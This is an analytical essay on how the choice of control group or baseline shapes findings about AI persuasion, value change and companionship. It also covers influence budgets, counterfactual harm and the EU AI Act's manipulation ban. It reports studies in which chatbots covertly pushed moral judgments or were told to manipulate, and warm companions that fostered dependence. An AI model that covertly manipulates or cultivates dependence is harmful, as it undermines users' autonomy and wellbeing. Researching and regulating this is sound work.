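Most of the larger persuasion experiments don't measure what conversation adds to text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Their main control group had no persuasive conversation, so the result is close to the total effect of talking to a persuasive AI. GPT-4.5, for example, moved opinions by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale.

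They also had some people read a 200-word message that GPT-4.5 had written. People who talked to the model moved only 3.6 points further than those readers. So about two thirds of the total effect disappears when the control group reads persuasive text, even though the model and the experiment are the same. If Akbulut and colleagues had included a group with no information, their effects might also have looked much larger.

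Researchers disagree about whether conversation adds anything to text. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive persuasion was not clearly stronger than a generic AI-written message. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the earlier research as smaller in scale, and their own result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Google DeepMind results are consistent with conversation adding a lot to sparse cards and little to good ones.

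Even where conversation has a larger effect than the cards, the back-and-forth may not be the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to rely on information. A chatbot that talks for several minutes can easily give more information than six cards hold. To isolate the effect of interaction, Google DeepMind's researchers would have to give the control group as much material as the chatbot supplies, perhaps by showing them a transcript of somebody else's conversation.

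A control group can also talk to the same AI about something unrelated, such as pets. This holds constant the time spent and the novelty of chatting with a machine, so any remaining difference comes from the persuasive content. But it also hides any effect of the contact itself. If an hour of friendly chat about pets makes people trust a chatbot's later recommendations more, the baseline already includes that added trust.

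Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. Each group can serve as the other's control. Suppose the AI supporting Kamala Harris raises her rating by 3 points and the one supporting Donald Trump lowers it by 2. The groups end up 5 points apart, although neither AI changed her rating by that much. This comparison measures how much the result depends on which side the AI takes, which is what matters if one company could choose the side for millions of users. It misses any effect the two AIs share, such as making people more interested in politics.

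The participants also rated the candidates before and after the conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee doubted that such shifts mean much if they consist of committed supporters going from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had crossed 50. Google DeepMind's flip measure counts such crossings, but it ignores everyone who moved a long way without crossing. Another difference, which Nature Asia (2025) points out, is that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, while Gemini's goal was covert.

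About a third of the effect in the US election study remained after more than a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in their policy experiments. The Google DeepMind studies took their second rating straight after the conversation or the cards. Their odds ratios would grow over time if what people learn by talking fades more slowly than what they read, and shrink if it fades faster.

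A human persuader is the most demanding control. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with randomly chosen online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Beating a champion debater is evidence that AI changes what a campaign could achieve with a given number of conversations. But the debaters also persuade people, so the AI's lead over them could be small even if both changed opinions a lot.

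## Value priorities and AI companionship: comparing one AI with another

Comparing one AI with another misses the influence they share, as in the comparison of rival election chatbots. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 200 US adults to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the text, all three chatbots shifted people's value priorities, the weight they gave some values relative to others. But the shifts differed in size by at most 0.12 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 or more, so the researchers would have found no effect if they had compared the chatbots only with one another.

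### One conversation between two tasks without AI

Participants in this preregistered study completed three rounds of the same task. In each round, they read a real request for advice, wrote their own advice, and rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions. Each request involved a conflict between personal and social interests. In one, someone must choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner likes living.

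Only the second task involved AI. Three groups of 50 talked with a chatbot for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The chatbot's instructions named no values and told it to help people think without recommending anything. The fourth group read a text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma. This text was compiled from the output of the same three models.

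The main outcome was personal focus. This is the weight people give to openness to change and self-enhancement (values such as independence and achievement), minus the weight they give to conservation and self-transcendence (values such as tradition and care for others). If $\mu_{c,p}$ is the average personal focus of chatbot group $c$ at task $p$, and $B$ is the fixed-text group, the induced shift is

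$$\tau_{c,p} = (\mu_{c,p} - \mu_{c,1}) - (\mu_{B,p} - \mu_{B,1})$$

The formula uses two baselines. It measures each group's change from its own first answers, then subtracts the corresponding change in the fixed-text group. At the second task, the shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. At the third task, it was between −0.06 and +0.08 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

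In the table, the changes from people's own first answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published changes in each group's value profile.

| Group | Second task, compared with own first answers | Third task, compared with own first answers | Second task, shift relative to fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.55 | +0.32 | +0.43 |
| Claude | +0.52 | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Gemini | +0.45 | +0.18 | +0.31 |
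| Fixed text | +0.11 | +0.22 | – |

At the third task, people who had talked to ChatGPT or Claude were still about 0.3 points more personally focused than in their own first answers. The effect disappeared only in comparison with the fixed-text control group, whose personal focus had risen. Between the second and third tasks, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and rose by 0.11 in the fixed-text group, so about a third of the narrowing of the gap came from the fixed-text group.

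### What each baseline leaves out

A person's own first answers are a poor baseline here because the dilemma changed from task to task. Someone might first advise a young man who wants to move out although his family relies on him to care for a younger sibling, and then advise somebody about a job. The adviser could easily become more personally focused without any AI. The questionnaire also used a different set of 19 descriptions for each task, and average scores for some values differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, as large as the effect under study.

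Rahman and colleagues rotated the dilemmas and questionnaires so that every group got them in the same mix of orders. This makes the groups comparable, but it can't separate the AI's effect from the dilemma's effect in any one person or remove the effect of doing such a task repeatedly.

The fixed-text group deals with these problems, but comparing the chatbot groups with it cannot reveal the effect of exposure to AI-written considerations. Suppose repeating the task changes personal focus by $r$, exposure to AI-written considerations changes it by $s$, and conversation adds a further $c$. If the effects are additive, the chatbot groups change by $r + s + c$ and the fixed-text group by $r + s$, so the difference is $c$, whatever the size of $s$. A group that wrote its advice without any AI would have changed by $r$ alone, and comparing the chatbot groups with it would have given $s + c$.

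We therefore can't tell how much of the fixed-text group's 0.11 rise in personal focus came from the text. The group's personal focus rose about as much at the third task, when nobody used AI, which suggests that repetition explains much of the rise. But the text might also have had a delayed effect.

Even $c$ may not be due entirely to the chatbot. People in the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second task, and the extra time to think could have shifted their priorities.

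The third task could also serve as a baseline, since the same people then worked without AI. Against that baseline, the chatbots raised personal focus by only 0.20 to 0.27 points. The figure is lower because personal focus was drifting upwards from task to task. This baseline also assumes that the conversation had no lasting effect, but the third task was meant to test whether it did. Switching off X's algorithm was an unreliable baseline for the same reason.

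A shift in the average can fade while other effects remain. At the third task, people's value profiles differed less from one another than at the start in all three chatbot groups, by 8% to 22%. In the fixed-text group, they differed 12% more. The difference from the fixed-text group was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini. Chatbot users had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but not detectably more alike in which values they put first.

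### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Comparing two AIs that push in different directions reveals influence, but it doesn't show which AI caused it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. In the first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that.

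Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately after the discussions, the groups were 0.90 standard deviations apart in their inclination to follow rules and 0.98 apart in their inclination to judge by consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

The second study, with 274 people, added a group that answered the dilemmas without AI. Compared with this group, people who used the rule-based chatbot were 0.77 standard deviations more inclined to follow rules and 0.75 less inclined to judge by consequences. The other chatbot made people 0.67 more inclined to judge by consequences and had no significant effect on rule-following. The gap in rule-following therefore came almost entirely from the rule-based chatbot, while both chatbots contributed to the gap in judging by consequences.

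The choice of baseline may also have hidden an effect in the first study. When Lyu and colleagues compared the answers of people who used the rule-based chatbot with those people's earlier answers, they found no significant fall in how much they judged by consequences. Perhaps people judge more by consequences when they see the same dilemmas again, which would have masked a fall. Or the two samples may have differed.

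### Persuasive chats and chats about cats

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used unrelated conversation as the control, with the same people in both conditions. In Hong Kong, 53 participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

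For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all the acts again.

| Ratings | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tried to lower (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
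| Neutral chat (same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot tried to raise (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (same 26 people) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and even grew, but the neutral averages are a weak baseline for that claim because they combine high and low ratings. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, a pattern called regression to the mean. These movements largely cancel out in the neutral condition, but in the persuasive condition they look like successful persuasion.

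The researchers checked for this by looking separately at neutral ratings that began above 5. These had not changed straight after the chat, which supports the immediate effect. Two weeks later they had fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered barely changed. The induced shift is the difference between the two conditions, so it had shrunk relative to this matching control, even though the effect had grown relative to people's starting ratings. Teng and colleagues nevertheless treat the stability of the lowered ratings as evidence of lasting persuasion.

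Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. If five minutes of careful thought about an act makes people's judgments less extreme, an impartial discussion could have produced the same pattern. A chat about cats can't rule this out the way an impartial chat about the same act could.

### A month with a warmer or colder AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-70B in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The versions differed in how much relationship-seeking behavior they showed toward the user, such as joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had personal experiences.

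They did this with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it processed text. They scaled the vector by a multiplier, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the model was very warm and sociable, and at $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal. At $\lambda = 0$ they added nothing, so the model behaved as it does by default.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and to either personal topics or UK policy. The main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, so the control is a cold AI rather than the default model or a month without AI. The researchers trusted the steered versions more because, in simulated tests, users could easily talk the unsteered model into changing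 its style.

A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation with the study's AI and then no further contact with it for a month. They came from the same recruitment pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
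| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell overall, faster with warmer AI |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose overall, faster with warmer AI |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, which psychologists associate with dependence. People found the warm AI less engaging over the month but grew sadder about losing it. In 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose. The researchers estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one. The estimate was one for every 11 people given a warm AI and personal topics instead of a cold AI and policy topics.

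The warm AI's lead in engagement shrank because its ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from the comparison group, so the smaller lead can't be explained only by people tiring of the warm AI.

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all peaked at a warmth setting of about $\lambda = 0.5$ and were lower at 1, so an average over the two warm settings understates the effect of a moderately warm AI. This matters because, when the researchers scored 100 models on the same behaviour, the median model released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28.

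### Zero steering is not zero influence

At $\lambda = 0$ the researchers do not steer the model, but it can still influence users, so this setting is not necessarily a no-influence baseline. The unsteered model talks with people every weekday in the manner its developer trained into it. If Kirk and colleagues had started from a typical 2025 model, their model would have been noticeably warmer at $\lambda = 0$.

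Wanting also increased across the trial as a whole. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Someone who never had the AI would have no conversations to miss, so comparing one AI setting with another leaves out any attachment that comes from daily use.

A negative setting isn't free of influence either. Of the participants who chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end, 15.8% at the coldest setting felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. A cold AI might put people off AI company altogether, and the warm-minus-cold comparison would then count that as an effect of warmth. Suppose people's intention to seek AI company would be 30 with no AI. The gap would be 6 points if a warm AI raised it to 36 and a cold one left it at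 30, but also if the warm AI raised it to 33 and the cold one lowered it to 27.

The results on emotional health depend on the comparison group. People who discussed personal topics for a month ended up slightly worse off than people who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, though the comparison with the single-conversation group wasn't randomised.

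The unsteered model is best understood as a default policy, and it is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know how a warmer tone would affect existing users. To learn how having an AI companion affects people, researchers would need to randomly assign some participants to a month without one.

### Six minutes, two weeks or a month

The timing of the comparison can change the conclusion as much as the choice of control can. Developers often train chatbots on preferences that people express after a single interaction, which is when the warm AI had its 11-point lead in engagement. A developer who waited for the twentieth session would have seen a 4-point lead, along with signs of attachment that one session can't reveal.

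Kirk and colleagues found that a single conversation with a warm AI had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI company a month later, while a month of conversations raised it by 5.8 points. But the groups also differed in how recently they had used the AI. People in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last regular conversation, while people in the other trial answered a month after their only one. We therefore can't conclude that repetition makes the effect last, because the 5.8-point increase might have faded after a month's break.

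The follow-up question can also affect whether a shift appears to last. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma for the third task, which took about six minutes, and the shift relative to the control had disappeared by the end of that task. Two other studies, by Teng and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, still found effects after two weeks, but they asked about the same cases that people had discussed. Someone can remember a conclusion about a nepotistic manager without weighing values differently in general. The chatbots in those two studies also argued for particular judgments or principles, which may have made a more lasting impression.

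A shift that lasts only minutes can still matter if it occurs during a decision. Suppose a person consults a chatbot about every major choice, and each conversation makes them more personally focused for 15 minutes. A questionnaire given on another day would show no change in their values, even though they made every one of those choices under the chatbot's influence. Researchers have to compare people at the moment of choice to detect such a brief shift. Detecting a lasting change requires waiting and then measuring both groups again, since the control group's answers may also have changed in the meantime.

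## Baselines chosen for the setting: influence budgets, definitions of harm and EU law

Researchers can compare the same chatbot with several control groups and report every result, but anyone who sets a limit on influence has to decide which comparison counts, because the AI either stays within the limit or breaks it. Kanwal and Tran limit how far and how fast an AI may move a person's preferences away from a reference policy, and they let whoever applies the limit choose that policy to suit the setting.

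### A budget for influence

Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $\theta_t$ the person's preferences at step $t$. The divergence between the two policies at that step is

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The AI has to keep within two limits:

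$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

$B$ is the total influence budget and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit at each step. For an AI that teaches, the suggested reference is a human tutor.

Suppose a student's interest in mathematics starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how it would change over four months without tutoring, with a human tutor and with an AI tutor.

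| Month | No tutoring | Human tutor | AI tutor | AI's distance from no tutoring | AI's distance from human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 48 | 51 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 52 | 55 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 56 | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 52 | 12 |

With a budget of 20 and a limit of 5 at each step, the AI exceeds the step limit in the first month and the budget in the third if the baseline is no tutoring, but it stays well within both if the baseline is the human tutor.

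The human tutor seems the better reference if we already accept that good teachers make students keener on their subject. But somebody has to decide how inspiring this tutor is. And if the student's family could never have paid for one, the reference sets a standard of acceptable influence but doesn't predict what would have happened to her without the AI.

A distance also counts shortfalls. Suppose a dull homework app leaves the student's interest at 40 throughout. Its distances from the human tutor are 4, 8, 12 and 16, which add up to 40, so it breaks both limits even though it hasn't changed her interest. Kanwal and Tran worry about large or rapid shifts that a system causes, so they presumably don't intend this. A designer could penalise the AI only for influencing her more than a human tutor would, but would then also need the no-tutoring baseline to measure each one's influence.

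The step limit caps $\Delta_\theta$, which is the whole distance from the reference at step $t$, not the distance added since the previous step. It therefore doesn't control speed, although Kanwal and Tran describe it that way. With a limit of 5, an AI may move the student four points from the reference in one month, but an AI that moves her one point each month breaks the limit in the sixth. The budget counts the same shift again at every step, so a two-point shift that lasts a year uses 24 points of it. $B$ therefore limits how long a shift lasts as well as its size, and a designer can't set it sensibly without knowing how long the interaction will last.

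The formula also compares expected preferences, which can hide large effects. If the AI tutor had an even chance of leaving the student's interest at 36 or 76 after four months, her expected interest would be 56, the same as with the human tutor, so the divergence would be zero.

Kanwal and Tran's framework uses a different baseline for beliefs, the student's own accuracy one step earlier. They found in earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes what they want. One of their limits therefore requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences do not, in expectation, grow from one step to the next. If a classmate is about to convince a student that nobody improves at mathematics after age twelve, the AI has to correct the classmate or break the limit. This is interference,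 but many people would want a tutor to do it.

### Harm compared with a default

An influence budget restricts good and bad changes alike. A designer who wants to restrict only harm still needs a baseline, because on the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. If the AI takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

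$$h(a, x, y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have produced, and $U$ measures how good each outcome is for the person. The formula counts only the cases where the default would have turned out better.

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, so counting survivors in a trial wouldn't reveal a difference between them. But compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10% of all patients who would have recovered without it but die from it.

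Richens and colleagues calculate harm from a causal model, the person's utility function and a default action, and they leave the choice of default to whoever is asking. Suppose a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 gives the patient nothing. The natural default is treatment 1, and there is a 30% chance that the patient dies but would have lived with treatment 1. If a passer-by with no duty of care also gives the patient nothing, the patient's chances are the same, but the natural default is no treatment, so the harm is zero.

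In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility, $d$, instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than $d$ when some alternative would have caused a better one. They give the example of a diner who doesn't tip. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, it's reasonable to set $d$ at the utility of receiving a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, $d$ is the utility of not receiving one, so the diner has only failed to do the waiter a favour.

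The same distinction would apply to the dull homework app. If a school has replaced its tutors with the app, a student might reasonably expect the interest a tutor would have given her, and the app falls short of that. A student who downloads it for free and never had a tutor has no such expectation. A default level can express this difference without any claim about what would have happened to either student.

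Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is relative to a default action, the default action itself can never be harmful. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and causes a fatal allergic reaction has done no harm. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default in that case. They object in turn that using a default level can put the blame on the wrong person. In their example, an officer doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier, and a sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot him. They argue that by Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue attempt could have saved him.

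Both definitions make it easier to see what people disagree about. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because an AI missed a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the outcome with that of a human diagnosis. The hospital says that using the AI was the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes of that policy. If they agree on the facts, they can see that their dispute is about the default. Neither definition determines which default is right, and Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general recipe for choosing one.

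Even if everyone agreed on the default, they would still have to decide whether to judge a preference change by the person's original preferences or the new ones. The medical examples avoid this difficulty because a patient prefers to live whichever treatment the doctor chooses, so one utility function $U$ can score every outcome. But if a feed turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he is worse off by his original preferences and better off by his new ones.

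### A decision the person would not otherwise have taken

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act makes a comparison of this kind part of a legal ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) quote the article in full and divide it into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
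- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take one they "would not have otherwise taken".
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

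The word "otherwise" requires a baseline, which the guidelines describe in three ways. One passage compares people's decisions with what they would normally have decided without the manipulative techniques. Another, on deception, refers to behaviour that would not have happened without the interaction with the AI or the deceptive content. A third states that manipulation usually leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

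Different baselines can give different answers. For example, a chatbot might accurately describe a risky fund to a saver, then falsely tell her that the offer closes tonight. She invests and loses most of her savings.

| Comparison | What she would have done | Did the chatbot's conduct change her decision? |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Kept her money in the bank, never having heard of the fund | Yes |
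| Same chatbot, no false deadline | Invested anyway, because the description appealed to her | No |
| Same chatbot, but she knows the deadline is false | Refused, because she no longer trusts the chatbot | Yes |

The article's wording favours a baseline that removes only the technique, because the decision has to result from the impairment the technique causes. The European Commission also asks for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. If the baseline removed the whole chatbot, the effect of an accurate description would be counted as an effect of the false deadline. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the closest match to the legal test is therefore the comparison between the two steered models, only one of which was instructed to manipulate, rather than the comparison with information cards.

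Sometimes removing the technique removes the whole interaction. In one example from the guidelines, a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Without the impersonation there would be no conversation, so removing the technique gives the same baseline as removing the AI. This may be why the passage on deception uses the broader wording.

Full awareness can't be the whole test, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. Someone who knows exactly how an app keeps her hooked may go on using it anyway. If we compared her behaviour with what she would do if fully aware, we would find no difference and the technique would seem harmless.

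The answer also depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose a system uses deceptive posts for a year to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives his savings to a fraudulent campaign. He would still have donated without the posts he saw that day, but not without the whole year's posts. The article sets no starting date. Under the guidelines, though, psychological harm can build up over time, and the effect on behaviour doesn't depend on when the harm appears, as with addiction-like behaviour. This favours the longer comparison, because the shorter one, like a stepwise baseline, would miss any manipulation slow enough to change what people want before they act on it.

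### Whose decision, and why only decisions?

A regulator doesn't have to prove what Bob himself would have done. The guidelines follow EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to change the decision of an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Under the AI Act, the standard is an average individual in the group that the system targets. Courts and authorities judge how such a person would typically react and don't need statistics to do so. In 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

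This makes the law enforceable without a randomised experiment for every case, but an average can hide the people who suffer most. If a technique leads one person in twenty to gamble away their savings, the average member of the group may be unaffected. The guidelines therefore let authorities consider specific individuals when the average is a poor guide, for example when an AI tailors its manipulation to each person. Authorities then face the original problem of working out what one particular person would have done.

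The ban compares decisions, which can change without any change in preferences. The saver who believed the false deadline wanted the same things before and after, but was wrong about the time available. Preferences can also change without any decision that a regulator could point to. A feed might make a reader less interested in long articles by showing her short, accurate ones for a year. That would change what she wants, but probably without using a banned technique or causing significant harm.

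The guidelines narrow this gap slightly. They mention effects on how people form values, opinions and beliefs, and they treat emotional dependence on an AI companion as a possible cause of significant harm. But a change in values, however large, isn't enough for a violation, because the article still requires a distorted decision and actual or likely harm.

### No baseline is neutral

Every baseline here leaves other influences in place. Without the chatbot, the saver still sees advertisements, listens to her friends and perhaps consults another AI. The guidelines accept some of this background influence by stating that advertising is not manipulative in itself. The human tutor also has a syllabus and opinions. Kanwal and Tran argue that a system that structures interaction is "never neutral", because it makes some actions easier and others harder. They also cite feminist and critical race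 scholarship on how inequality shapes what people want from work and care. Calling what happens without AI "natural" could therefore give the influence of advertisers and employers a legitimacy that we deny to the AI's influence.

One reply is that a baseline can be useful for comparison even if nobody thinks it is good. Doctors who test a drug against a sugar pill are not recommending sugar pills. Richens and colleagues similarly liken choosing a default action to choosing the control treatment in a trial. The AI tutor may have raised the student's interest by 20 points compared with no tutoring and by 4 compared with a human tutor, but neither figure implies that her interest should have stayed at the baseline. This reply works for measurement, as long as whoever reports the figure also names the baseline.

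It is much weaker once the baseline enters an objective. Richens and colleagues propose an objective that subtracts harm from utility:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on avoiding harm. Suppose an old feed gives 30 of its 100 users a compulsive habit, which costs each of them one point of utility. A new feed would give only 10 users the habit, but they are people whom the old feed would have left unharmed. Nobody would develop the habit without a feed. With $\lambda = 3$, the scores are:

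| | Old feed | New feed | Feed the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −30 | −10 | |
| Harm if the default is the old feed | 0 | 10 | |
| Score if the default is the old feed | −30 | −40 | Old feed |
| Harm if the default is no feed | 30 | 10 | |
| Score if the default is no feed | −120 | −40 | New feed |

With the old feed as the default, the AI keeps it, although the old feed gives three times as many people the habit. The designer may have chosen the old feed only as a convenient comparison, but the formula counts none of the harm it does. Beckers and colleagues' objection applies here too, and now it affects what the AI does. The AI prefers the old feed whenever $\lambda$ is above 2, and Richens and colleagues used weights of 10 and 100 when they applied their method to drug doses.

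The default makes no difference if $\lambda$ is zero. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. Changing the default therefore shifts this difference by the same amount for every action and leaves their ranking unchanged. So a baseline favours no action only if the objective gives equal weight to gains and losses relative to it. Designers add a harm penalty to weight losses more heavily, which rewards the AI for staying close to the default.

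More recent work has the same asymmetry. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise an action according to how often it leaves people worse off than a reference action, which the designer specifies or takes from a baseline policy. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages, and medication is the reference. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms half the patients at each stage. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate. Since surgery had the higher total at that stage, at least one patient must have done worse on medication, but the harm rate doesn't count that loss.

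A designer who is unsure which baseline to use might require the AI to stay within an influence budget for several baselines at once. For the student, this is impossible by the third month, when her interest would be 40 without tutoring and 52 with a human tutor, because no level of interest is within 5 points of both. The designer could raise the limit to 8 points, which would just cover the 16-point gap in the fourth month, but this would allow more influence under either baseline. Otherwise, the designer has to decide whether the student should be as interested as she would be with a human tutor or as she would be without tutoring.

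The AI Act also gives companies a reason to care about a baseline, since a violation can cost them millions. But a company doesn't break the ban merely by getting people to act differently than they otherwise would. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Although the chatbot changes its users' behavior a lot, the ban doesn't apply because it is unlikely to cause them significant harm.
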